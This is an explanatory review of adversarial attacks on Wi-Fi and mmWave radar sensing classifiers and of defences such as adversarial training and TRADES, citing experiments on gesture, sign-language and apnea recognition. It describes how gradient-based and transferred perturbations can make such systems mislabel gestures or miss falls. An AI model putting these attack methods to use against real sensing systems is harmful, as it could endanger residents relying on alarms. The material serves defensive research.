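# Adversarial training and distillation as defences for Wi-Fi and mmWave sensing models

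## How wireless sensing models work and how they are attacked

Wireless sensing uses radio signals to work out what people in a room are doing. A Wi-Fi router or a small radar on a wall sends out radio waves, which bounce off walls, furniture and bodies. When somebody moves, the reflections change, and a neural network can learn which changes go with which movement. Most of the research concerns two tasks. Human activity recognition (HAR) labels what a person is doing, from a hand gesture to a fall, and human identification (HID) labels who the person is, often from the way they walk. Wireless sensing works in the dark and needs no camera or wearable device, which makes it attractive for homes and care facilities.

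As with image classifiers, an attacker can make the networks return a wrong label by changing the input slightly in a carefully computed way. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Some defences change how the network learns. Adversarial training includes adversarial examples with their correct labels in training, and defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first.

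### From movement to Wi-Fi data

A Wi-Fi signal reaches its receiver along many paths at once, one of them straight and others by way of walls or a person. Each path weakens and delays the signal by its own amount, and the receiver picks up the sum. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Path to Diversity*, a tutorial on Wi-Fi sensing, write this sum for frequency f and time t as

H(f, t) = Σₗ aₗ(t) · e^(−j2πf·dₗ(t)/c)

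where aₗ is the attenuation on path l, dₗ is the length of that path and c is the speed of light. The exponential stands for a rotation. Each path contributes an arrow whose length is the strength of the reflection and whose angle, the phase, depends on how many wavelengths fit into the path. At 5 GHz a wavelength is 6 centimetres. A hand that lengthens its reflected path by 3 centimetres turns its arrow through half a circle, so a reflection that had strengthened the total now weakens it, while the arrows from the walls stay where they were. Speed appears as the rate of turning: a path that grows by 1.5 metres per second turns its arrow 25 times per second, and this rate is the Doppler shift.

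Receivers already measure H, because they have to undo the channel's distortion before they can decode data. Every packet opens with a training field, a fixed sequence that both devices have stored. The receiver compares the sequence it receives with the stored one to get a complex number for each subcarrier (one of the narrow frequency slices into which Wi-Fi divides its band) and each pair of transmitting and receiving antennas. These numbers are the channel state information, or CSI. Their amplitudes are fairly reliable, but their phases are much less so because the two devices run on separate oscillators and clocks. Wang and colleagues describe four resulting phase errors, one of which adds a new random offset to every packet. Many systems therefore keep only the amplitudes. Others divide one antenna's reading by that of its neighbour on the same device, which cancels the errors they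 share.

The readings, stacked over time, form a three-dimensional block of numbers called the CSI tensor. Yin, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks and Countermeasures in Deep Learning-Based Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition*, use blocks of 200 time points by 30 subcarriers by 3 antennas, or 18,000 amplitudes per gesture. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, use blocks of 14,000 or 85,500 numbers, depending on the dataset. In the full complex data, differences between antennas reflect a path's direction of arrival, differences between subcarriers reflect its delay, and changes over time reflect its Doppler shift.

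A wireless link detects a movement only to the extent that it changes the length of a signal path. As *MotionQ* (2026) explains, the same gesture therefore produces different data when the user turns round or someone moves the router. Many Wi-Fi papers address this with "domain-adversarial training", which adapts a model to new rooms and users. Despite its name, this is a different method from adversarial training against attacks.

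### What a radar feeds its classifier

A millimetre-wave (mmWave) radar measures distance and speed more directly. It transmits chirps, short tones whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns from an object at distance d, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency. The difference between the two frequencies, called the beat frequency, is 2dS/c, where S is the slope of the chirp and c is the speed of light. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the three Fourier transforms that follow. The transform within one chirp gives range, the transform across successive chirps gives velocity, and the transform across antennas gives angle. The radar used in *Beyond Gait* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) can separate objects that differ by 8.4 centimetres in range or 0.09 metres per second in speed, but its angular resolution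 is a coarse 28.6 degrees.

Classifiers receive these measurements in several forms. A range-Doppler map is a grid with distance along one axis and velocity along the other, and each cell holds the strength of the reflection. A gesture is recorded as a sequence of these grids. A micro-Doppler spectrogram leaves out distance and plots velocity against time, so a swinging arm appears separately from the trunk. *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers treat both kinds of frame as images with one colour channel and pass them to convolutional networks, the standard type for image recognition. The gesture clips in that study are 50 range-Doppler frames long.

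Point clouds require a further step, a threshold test that keeps only cells whose reflection stands out from the background. Each remaining cell becomes a point with a position and a velocity. A clip in *Beyond Gait* holds 20 frames of 128 points with four values each, or 10,240 values in total. The processing also removes anything that does not move, so a person sitting still almost disappears from the data.

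Each data format has drawbacks. *DAP* (2026) points out that flat spectrum images lose spatial information, while point-cloud methods often neglect velocity. According to *A Two-Stage Shape- and Motion-Aware Framework for mmWave-based Human Mesh Recovery* (2026), unthresholded radar data are richer than the point cloud but include clutter and stray reflections that the network has to handle. The format also matters to an attacker, because a slight change in the echo carries over almost directly to a spectrogram but alters a point cloud only if it shifts an existing point or pushes a cell across the threshold.

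### From input to label

The activity recogniser in *Beyond Gait* shows how a network gets from such a clip to a word. A first stage condenses the 128 points of each frame into a list of 1,024 numbers. A second, recurrent stage processes the 20 lists in order, which lets the network tell sitting down from standing up. The last layer gives one score, or logit, per activity, and the softmax function turns the logits ℓ into probabilities that add up to one:

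pₐ = e^(ℓₐ) / Σₖ e^(ℓₖ)

The activity with the highest probability is the answer. Wi-Fi models follow the same plan with other layers at the front.

During training, the computer compares the network's output with the correct label y using a loss, usually L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to y. The loss is close to zero when that probability is high. The computer then calculates the gradient of the loss, which is how L would change if each weight in the network were slightly larger, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Attackers instead hold the weights fixed and calculate the gradient with respect to the input, which shows them which CSI amplitudes to raise and which to lower to increase the loss. If the loss rises enough, the input crosses a decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible inputs where the predicted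 label changes.

### What an attacker wants and can reach

*Noise, Why Can't You Bend?*, by Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of a resident who makes the gesture for "Turn on the Light". An attacker's perturbation alters the sensed signal, and the system reads the gesture as "Open the Door". An attack that disrupts fall detection may also leave an elderly person lying on the floor with no alarm raised.

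Both are evasion attacks, which alter the input to a trained model. Poisoning attacks tamper with the training data instead. In an evasion attack, the attacker replaces the clean input x with x + δ, keeps the perturbation δ below a size limit, and succeeds when the predicted label changes.

To open the door, an attacker needs a targeted attack, which forces a particular wrong label. An untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label, is easier to achieve and is enough to make fall detection fail. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes use untargeted attacks on activity recognition and targeted attacks on identification. They find identification far more resistant, but some of the difference may come from the harder goal rather than the task.

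Attackers also differ in what they can access. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute its gradients exactly. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights, so they usually train their own substitute model, called a surrogate, and compute perturbations on that. These perturbations often fool the real model too, a property known as transferability. Black-box attackers vary in how much they know. Ozbulak and colleagues distinguish between attackers who have the victim model's architecture but not its training data, those who have the data but not the architecture, and those who have neither and must use similar data and a similar model. Yin and colleagues consider an attacker who doesn't even have the list of gestures. This attacker eavesdrops on the Wi-Fi signals, clusters the recordings by similarity, trains a surrogate using the cluster numbers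 as labels, and still succeeds about 80% of the time on average.

An attacker can introduce the perturbation digitally or over the air. In a digital attack, the attacker edits the numbers after the receiver has extracted them, for instance through malware or malicious firmware. In an over-the-air attack, the attacker changes the radio signal itself. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack*, alter the training field at the router to shield residents from devices that track them without consent. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes reflective tags that distort a radar's echoes.

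Most studies of defences use digital attacks, partly because gain control and synchronisation inside a receiver have no usable gradient, so the standard methods cannot compute the worst over-the-air perturbation. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes regard the digital setting as an upper bound on the damage, since the attacker does not face fading, interference or timing errors. That seems right about the setting, but a given attack algorithm may miss the most harmful perturbation within its limit, in which case the experiment understates what a better digital attacker could do.

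### How attackers compute the perturbation

The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here f is the network and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attacker moves every input value up or down by the same small amount, ε, according to the sign of its gradient. For a targeted attack, y becomes the desired wrong label, and the attacker reverses the step to lower the loss on that label.

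A linear model, whose score is a weighted sum w·x, shows why such small changes can matter. If the input has n values and the weights have an average magnitude m, changing every value by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by εmn. The shift grows with n because all the changes move the score the same way. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. With equal weights, it typically shifts the score by about εm√n, which is about 134 times less for the 18,000 amplitudes of a Wi-Fi gesture. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. It also explains how a sensing model can tolerate the ordinary noise of a radio channel but fail under a much weaker perturbation designed by an attacker.

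Madry and colleagues proposed projected gradient descent (PGD) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The attack takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the size limit. When they ran it from many random starting points, the runs ended at similar maxima of the loss. According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), they argued from this that no attack that relies on gradients alone should do much better.

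Auto-PGD (APGD), from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), sets its step size automatically. It uses momentum, halves the step size when the loss stops rising, and returns the best perturbation found.

DeepFool approximates the nearby decision boundaries as flat surfaces, moves the input towards the closest one, and repeats until the predicted label changes. The resulting perturbation is close to the smallest that would change the label, but the attacker cannot choose the new label.

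A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is one fixed δ that causes errors on most inputs. Yin and colleagues build theirs by going through a set of recordings and adding a DeepFool step whenever the current δ fails to change the model's prediction. An attacker outside the device usually cannot read the victim's input in advance, so universal perturbations suit this kind of attack.

PGD-type attacks vary widely in strength. Yin and colleagues run PGD for one to three steps, whereas Gopalakrishnan and Hailes run APGD for 100 steps from five random starting points. Small differences in method also matter. When Yin and colleagues attacked an undefended sign-language recogniser at equal perturbation power, FGSM succeeded 61.4% of the time, single-step PGD 86.3%, and three-step PGD 89.5%. Most of the gain comes from following the gradient itself instead of its sign, which is the only difference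 between their single-step PGD and FGSM. This is probably because they limit the perturbation's total power. Under that limit, the best single step puts most of the change where the gradient is steepest, whereas FGSM spreads it evenly.

### Measuring the attack and the damage

Wireless researchers usually state the size of an attack as the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), the power of the perturbation divided by the power of the clean signal:

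PSR = P_δ / P_x, or in decibels 10 · log₁₀(P_δ / P_x)

Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the ratio of the perturbation's norm (its length as a vector) to the signal's norm is the square root of the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR). If the PSR is given in decibels, the ratio of norms is 10^(PSR/20). For example, a PSR of 0.0005 means that the perturbation has 1/2000 of the signal's power and about 2.2% of its norm.

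| PSR as a number | PSR in decibels | Share of the signal's norm | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −40 dB | 1% | Clean and attacked waveforms almost coincide in a plot by Yin and colleagues |
| 0.0005 | about −33 dB | 2.2% | Top of the range for white-box attacks in Yin and colleagues |
| 0.01 | −20 dB | 10% | Budget at which Gopalakrishnan and Hailes train their defences |
| 0.1 | −10 dB | 31.6% | Budget at which Gopalakrishnan and Hailes test them |
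| 0.32 | −5 dB | 56% | Largest white-box budget in Gopalakrishnan and Hailes |

An attack at −10 dB has 200 times the power of one at a power ratio of 0.0005, so a defence that holds at the lower figure may fail at the higher one. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes give their attack budgets as signal-to-noise ratios, which reverses the sign, so their "40 dB" is the weakest attack and their "5 dB" the strongest.

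Even equal PSRs are only roughly comparable between studies, because the ratio depends on what counts as signal. Raw amplitudes are well above zero, and their constant part adds to the signal's power without carrying information about movement. Normalising each subcarrier to a mean of zero removes it, so the same PSR then allows a smaller perturbation relative to the original recording.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the model labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack at a stated strength. An ASR means little without the clean accuracy, because a model that labelled every input "walking" would be useless even though no attack could change its output. If a model has a clean accuracy of 95% and an untargeted attack flips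 20% of the inputs it had labelled correctly, its robust accuracy is 76%. Robust accuracy can't be calculated this way for a targeted attack, because an attack that aims for "open the door" but produces "draw a circle" counts as a failure in the ASR even though the label is wrong.

Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack, and a weak attack makes any model look robust. *Reliable evaluation* therefore combines four attacks, including two versions of APGD, and counts an input as safe only if all four fail on it. Two attacks that leave the same average accuracy can succeed on different inputs, in which case accuracy against both combined is lower than against either alone.

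## Adversarial training of Wi-Fi models and its cost in clean accuracy

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the recordings in the training set, and nothing in it keeps the answer steady when one of those recordings changes slightly. Adversarial training makes steadiness part of the goal, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* writes as

min_θ E [ max_(δ∈S) L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

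Here θ stands for the network's weights, S for the set of perturbations within the size limit, and E for the average over recordings x with correct labels y. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. If the trainer could solve the inner problem exactly and bring the loss close to zero, no permitted perturbation would make the network misclassify a training recording. In practice the trainer replaces the maximum with FGSM or a few steps of PGD, so a low loss shows only that this particular attack fails.

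### The training loop

For a Wi-Fi model, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of CSI recordings with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed, run the attack on each recording, and scale the perturbation to the chosen training PSR.
3. Compute the loss on the clean recordings and on the perturbed ones, using the correct labels for both, and add the two.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the sum.
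5. Repeat with the next batch, computing new perturbations against the new weights, until the loss stops falling.

The min-max formula includes only perturbed recordings, so adding the clean loss departs from it. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and adversarial losses equal weight. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports better results from combining the two losses than from the min-max formula alone, because the clean loss helps maintain accuracy on unattacked inputs.

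The weight update treats the perturbations as fixed, although they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the perturbations maximise it exactly. Neural networks meet neither condition, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the image experiments of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

The effect of adversarial training on the weights can be seen in a linear model. If the label y is +1 or −1, the model is right when its margin, y(w·x + b), is positive. An attacker who can change every input value by up to ε can lower the margin by up to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Goodfellow and colleagues show that adversarial training subtracts this amount from the margin before computing the loss. Roughly, a weight then helps only if its input adds more to the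 margin than the attacker can take away, so training pushes the weights on fainter inputs towards zero. The model therefore loses the information those inputs carried about the movement.

Training on random noise is a poor substitute for training on adversarial examples, because the noise's effects on the model's output mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, where FGSM caused an error rate of 89.4% in an ordinary network. Training with random changes of ±ε to each pixel reduced the error only to 86.2%, while training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%.

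### Training from scratch and retraining

A developer can start adversarial training from random weights or from a trained network. The second approach, called adversarial retraining, saves time, but it is a weaker defence if the developer computes the adversarial examples only once, against the original network. Retraining changes the weights, and an attacker can then compute new perturbations that were not in the training data.

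The initial weights matter most when the perturbation size limit is large. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) found that training from random weights did not reduce the adversarial loss enough, even on the training images. Training succeeded when it started from the weights of a network adversarially trained at a smaller limit. This supports raising the limit in stages more than it supports retraining in general, because it doesn't show that the weights of an ordinary network would work as well.

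### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors of an attacked model into two parts:

R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

The robust error R_rob is the share of inputs that the model mislabels under at least one permitted perturbation. The natural error R_nat is the share it mislabels without an attack. The boundary error R_bdy is the share of inputs that it labels correctly without an attack but that are close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted perturbation to move them across it.

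Their toy example shows how reducing natural error can increase error under attack. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that reproduces the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker who can shift the input by ε can always move it into a neighbouring stripe, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, so it does better under attack than the one that reproduces the stripes.

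From this analysis Zhang and colleagues derive a training method called TRADES, which minimises

E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_(δ∈S) L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second compares the outputs on the attacked and clean inputs, without using the label, and so pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The factor 1/λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the whole range, so the loss of clean accuracy evidently depends on the task.

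The decomposition holds for every classifier and allows both parts to be small, so it does not prove that robustness must lower clean accuracy. The conflict in the toy example arises because the stripes are as narrow as the perturbation. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured whether real images from different classes are that close together. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attack may change each value by at most 0.031.

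If classes lie at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest member is accurate and robust to perturbations smaller than r, because these leave the input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off "is not inherent" and attribute it to current training methods, which generalise poorly from training to test data. But their proof assumes that the location of every possible member of each class is known, when in practice only a finite sample is available for training.

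Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, reach the opposite conclusion by constructing data in which robustness and accuracy provably conflict. One input usually matches the label, while many others are each weakly correlated with the label but together nearly determine it. An accurate classifier has to use the weakly correlated inputs, but an attacker can reverse their correlation with the label by making small changes to them. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a related explanation, in which ordinary networks rely on features that predict the label well but are not robust to small perturbations.

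These results are compatible because they concern different data. Wi-Fi sensing data may well resemble the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed more closely than it does photographs. A finger movement changes thousands of CSI amplitudes slightly, and similar signs may differ only in the sum of such changes. Yang and colleagues measured distances only between images, so their results do not show how far apart Wi-Fi recordings of different signs are.

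Some of the loss in clean accuracy also comes from perturbing all training examples equally strongly. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and identified the images whose predicted class an attack could change with a tenth of the normal perturbation limit. Weakening the training perturbation for these images hardly changed the final robustness, and a suitable setting improved clean accuracy. Weakening it for the remaining images greatly reduced robustness. Full-strength perturbation of images near the decision boundary therefore seems to lower clean accuracy while adding almost no robustness.

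### The sign-language experiment

The most detailed Wi-Fi evidence comes from a 2025 study by Yin and colleagues in *IEEE Transactions on Mobile Computing*, which used two public datasets. Widar contains six gestures, such as clapping and drawing a zigzag, which three people performed 20 times each in a classroom. SignFi contains 276 sign-language gestures, with 20 recordings of each from a laboratory and 10 from a home. According to *FewSense* (2022), one user performed all 276 signs in both places.

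Yin and colleagues trained on a random 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest. For the laboratory signs, that leaves about 16 recordings per sign for training and four for testing. The network is a variant of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. Trained normally, it correctly labels 98.6% of clean test recordings when the person and room were also in the training data. A model trained on the laboratory recordings and tested on the home recordings had an accuracy of 7.8%.

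For the defence they minimised the sum of clean and adversarial loss, as in the loop above. They varied the training PSR and the attack, using FGSM or PGD with 4 to 16 steps, and left out DeepFool because it takes too long to compute. The clean accuracies of the resulting models were:

| Attack used in training | PSR 0.001 | PSR 0.003 | PSR 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 93.1% | 91.4% | 71.7% |
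| PGD, 4 steps | 86.7% | 74.2% | 0.22% |
| PGD, 8 steps | 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.09% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 69.7% | 74.8% | 0.02% |
| PGD, 16 steps | 16.4% | 2.0% | 0.90% |

Even the mildest setting noticeably reduces accuracy on clean recordings. FGSM training at a PSR of 0.001 raises the error rate from 1.4% to 6.9%, and four-step PGD at the same power raises it to 13.3%. Users would notice the extra errors every day, even if they were never attacked.

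Accuracy does not fall steadily, as ten-step PGD gives a higher accuracy at 0.003 than at 0.001. Yin and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so differences of a few points in this table may be due to chance. The general decline is too large to be explained that way.

### Why training collapsed

Random guessing among 276 signs gives an accuracy of 0.36%, so a network that scores 0.22% has learned nothing. Yin and colleagues explain that a larger PSR or a stronger attack raises the loss and keeps training from converging. Research on image models explains this failure more fully.

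Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that when the limit on perturbation size is high enough, a linear model's loss is lowest with all weights at zero, which makes its output the same for every input. At that point the attacker can take away more than any input contributes, so every nonzero weight does more harm than good. The proof does not extend to deep networks. However, deep networks usually start with weights close to zero, and in their experiments a larger limit made it harder for training to leave that region. Some runs ended with a constant classifier. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports the same outcome for small networks trained against PGD, even when those networks could learn the task well from clean images.

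The loss that Yin and colleagues use can favour a network that gives the same answer for every recording. A network that gives each of the 276 signs the same probability has a loss of log 276, or about 5.6, on both a clean recording and its attacked copy, so its total is 11.2 whatever the attacker does. A network that has zero loss on the clean recording has a higher total if the attack pushes the probability of the correct sign below about 1 in 76,000, which a strong attack on a confident network can do.

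These results do not rule out a sign recogniser that is robust at a PSR of 0.005. Going from one PGD step to three made the attack on the undefended model only slightly stronger, yet at a training PSR of 0.001, training with 16 steps instead of 4 cut clean accuracy from 86.7% to 16.4%. This suggests that the optimisation failed before reaching any limit set by the data. Liu and colleagues obtained better results on images, without extra computation, by starting with a small perturbation limit and raising it in cycles. Yin and colleagues report no such schedule, which would be the obvious thing to try first.

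### Gains against white-box attacks

Because of these losses, Yin and colleagues tested only the FGSM-trained and four-step PGD-trained models with a training PSR of 0.001. They attacked both at PSRs up to 0.0005, half the power used in training. The table shows the results at 0.0005, and its last three rows give the robust accuracy calculated from each success rate.

| | Ordinary model | FGSM-trained | PGD-trained |
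|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.6% | 93.1% | 86.7% |
| FGSM success | 61–64% | 6% | 8% |
| PGD success | 86–90% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| DeepFool success | 91.2% | 74.9% | 45.6% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | about 37% | 88% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 10–14% | 79% | 75% |
| Accuracy under DeepFool | 9% | 23% | 47% |

The conversion assumes that the success rate excludes recordings the model already mislabelled. It almost certainly does, because FGSM's 8% success rate is lower than the model's 13.3% error rate on clean recordings.

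Adversarial training makes the models much more robust to FGSM and PGD attacks, and FGSM training works better than PGD training despite taking less computation. PGD attacks succeed slightly less often against the PGD-trained model, but its clean accuracy is lower, so it still classifies fewer inputs correctly under attack. FGSM training can work this well when the perturbation limit is small because the loss is then nearly linear around each input, so one step finds much the same perturbation as several.

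DeepFool changes the ranking, succeeding against three-quarters of the recordings on the FGSM-trained model and nearly half on the PGD-trained one. Yin and colleagues attribute this to overspecialisation, meaning that each model learned to withstand the kind of attack used in its training. FGSM training is known to be prone to this. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes label leaking, in which a network learns to infer the correct label from the regular pattern that FGSM adds. One such network scored 76.6% on clean photographs and more than 86% on photographs altered by FGSM. But the FGSM-trained sign recogniser also resists PGD, so it can't simply have memorised the FGSM pattern.

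A weak PGD test probably explains part of the gap. DeepFool found working perturbations within the power limit for 45.6% of the recordings on the PGD-trained model, and PGD missed most of them. A thorough PGD attack should not fall so far behind DeepFool. When Zhang and colleagues attacked their image models with 20 steps of PGD, accuracy on the more robust model fell to 56.6%, compared with 61.4% under DeepFool. This comparison is loose because the two studies used different size limits. The PGD-trained recogniser's accuracy against a capable white-box attacker is still at most about 47%, so the 75% measured under PGD overstates its robustness.

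### Transferred perturbations

Yin and colleagues also tested a black-box attack. The attacker trains an ordinary surrogate model on recordings of the same signs from the other location, then uses it to compute a universal perturbation. At a PSR of 0.02, the perturbation from home recordings succeeded against an ordinary laboratory model 89.0% of the time, and the perturbation from laboratory recordings succeeded against an ordinary home model 94.8% of the time. Against models trained with four-step PGD, the success rate was about 2% or less.

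This is the best result in the study. The perturbation has 40 times the power of the white-box attacks but does much less damage, probably because an ordinary surrogate reveals the weaknesses of ordinary networks, and adversarial training changes which inputs the victim relies on. An attacker who suspects the defence can train the surrogate adversarially too. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, their model kept 87.6% accuracy against perturbations from an ordinary network but only 70.1% against perturbations from another adversarially trained one. The 2% therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't adapt. Many real attackers may not adapt, but a security claim can't depend on that.

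### Training time

On a single graphics card, FGSM training took 34.58 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data) and converged after 323 epochs, or about 3.1 hours. Four-step PGD took 46.58 seconds per epoch over 322 epochs, or about 4.2 hours. Training on Gaussian noise for randomised smoothing, the other defence in the study, took 4 seconds per epoch over 128 epochs, or less than nine minutes.

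Three additional gradient steps add only 12 seconds to an epoch, about 4 seconds each, so most of the 34.58 seconds for FGSM must come from something other than the gradient, probably the way the program generates and stores the examples. A more efficient implementation could narrow the gap considerably. The extra time is needed only during training, and the finished network runs exactly as fast as an ordinary one. For a model of this size, the lost clean accuracy matters far more than a few hours of computing.

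### An earlier case: detecting apnea

In a two-page conference poster from 2023, *Adversarial Attack and Defense for WiFi-based Apnea Detection System*, Ambalkar, Zhao and colleagues applied adversarial training to a system that detects apnea, a pause in breathing. A Raspberry Pi computer recorded CSI from a Wi-Fi router while a person breathed. The system checked that the person was still, filtered out outliers and frequencies unrelated to breathing, and selected the most responsive subcarriers. A convolutional network then decided whether the breathing showed apnea.

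The network's clean accuracy was 0.85. At a perturbation level of 0.8, FGSM lowered it to about 0.40 and PGD to 0.29. The momentum iterative method (MIM), which carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, lowered it to 0.25. Ambalkar and colleagues then retrained the network with adversarial examples added to the training data. Retraining with MIM examples worked best and raised accuracy under attack from 0.25 to 0.51.

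That doubles the accuracy, but it is still poor for a detector with only two possible outputs. Random guessing would do about as well if apnea and normal breathing were equally common in the test data. The poster does not give the retrained network's accuracy on clean recordings, so any loss of clean accuracy from retraining is unknown. It also does not relate the level of 0.8 to the signal's power, so the result cannot be compared with the PSRs in the sign-language experiment. The poster does show that retraining can recover part of the accuracy an attack removes from a Wi-Fi health monitor, but not enough for anyone to rely on its alarms during an attack.

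## Selective and consistency-based adversarial training

Yin and colleagues trained their sign-language recogniser with the same perturbation power for all recordings and scored every perturbed copy against the correct label. Selective adversarial training varies the size of the perturbation, or its weight in the loss, from one recording to the next. Consistency-based training perturbs all recordings alike, but it trains the network to give the clean and perturbed copies the same prediction instead of scoring each perturbed copy against the label.

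### Why one strength does not suit every recording

Suppose that recordings of two similar gestures lie 0.10 apart, in the units of the perturbation limit. A boundary halfway between them is 0.05 from each. With a limit of 0.04, the network can label both correctly under every permitted perturbation. With a limit of 0.08, the permitted perturbations of the two recordings overlap, so no boundary can classify them all correctly. Training still adjusts the boundary to reduce the loss on both, and the resulting compromise may misclassify other recordings nearby.

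In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) suspected that adversarially trained image networks lose clean accuracy because training uses the same perturbation limit for every image. They found the usual CIFAR-10 limit too large for some images, which reduced accuracy, and smaller than necessary for others, which left the network less robust than it could have been.

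Adversarial training also spends much of its computing time on recordings far from the decision boundary, whose perturbed versions hardly change the weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit is p_y − 1, where p_y is the probability of the correct label. If a perturbed recording still gets the correct label with a probability of 0.999, the gradient has a size of 0.001. At a probability of 0.5, it is 500 times larger. The attack steps take the same computing time in both cases.

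Training at a fixed PSR gives each Wi-Fi recording its own absolute limit, because a stronger signal gets a larger perturbation. But this limit depends on the signal's power, not on the recording's distance from the decision boundary. A strong recording of an ambiguous gesture therefore gets a large perturbation, even though a small one could push it across the boundary.

The selective methods can all be written as one formula:

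min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ωᵢ · L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ εᵢ

Standard adversarial training sets every weight ωᵢ to 1 and every perturbation limit εᵢ to the same ε. Selection by example leaves some recordings unperturbed (εᵢ = 0) or drops them (ωᵢ = 0). Selection by perturbation size gives each recording its own εᵢ, and selection by loss weight keeps one ε and varies ωᵢ.

### Varying the perturbation size

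Balaji and colleagues adjust the perturbation limit for each training image. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports that their method starts with as large a limit as possible, then adjusts it according to whether PGD finds a perturbation within that limit that causes the model to misclassify the image. The aim is to keep the perturbed image at the decision boundary without pushing it further into the wrong class.

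In experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues report higher clean accuracy with a marginal drop in robustness. Lowering the limit for all images also raises clean accuracy and reduces robustness, so this result alone would not be impressive. They also make the stronger claim that the adaptive limits give better clean accuracy than standard adversarial training at the same level of robustness.

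A closely related method, MMA, also chooses a limit for each image, based on the shortest perturbation that changes its predicted label. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* reports that MMA was no more robust than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks introduced in *Reliable evaluation*. This result is not conclusive for Balaji and colleagues' method, which aims mainly at clean accuracy. However, both methods set their limits by whether an attack succeeds during training. If that attack misses a short perturbation that would change the label, the method treats the image as safer than it is.

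The 2024 paper also criticises the amount of computation needed to search for a suitable limit. Its own method sets the limits with a predefined function, which adds no computation. The method gives much larger perturbations to examples that are already robust.

### Varying the loss weight

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) uses the same perturbation limit for every training example but varies the examples' weights. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that even very large networks may not have enough capacity to be smooth around every one, so training should use more of that capacity on the examples closest to the decision boundary.

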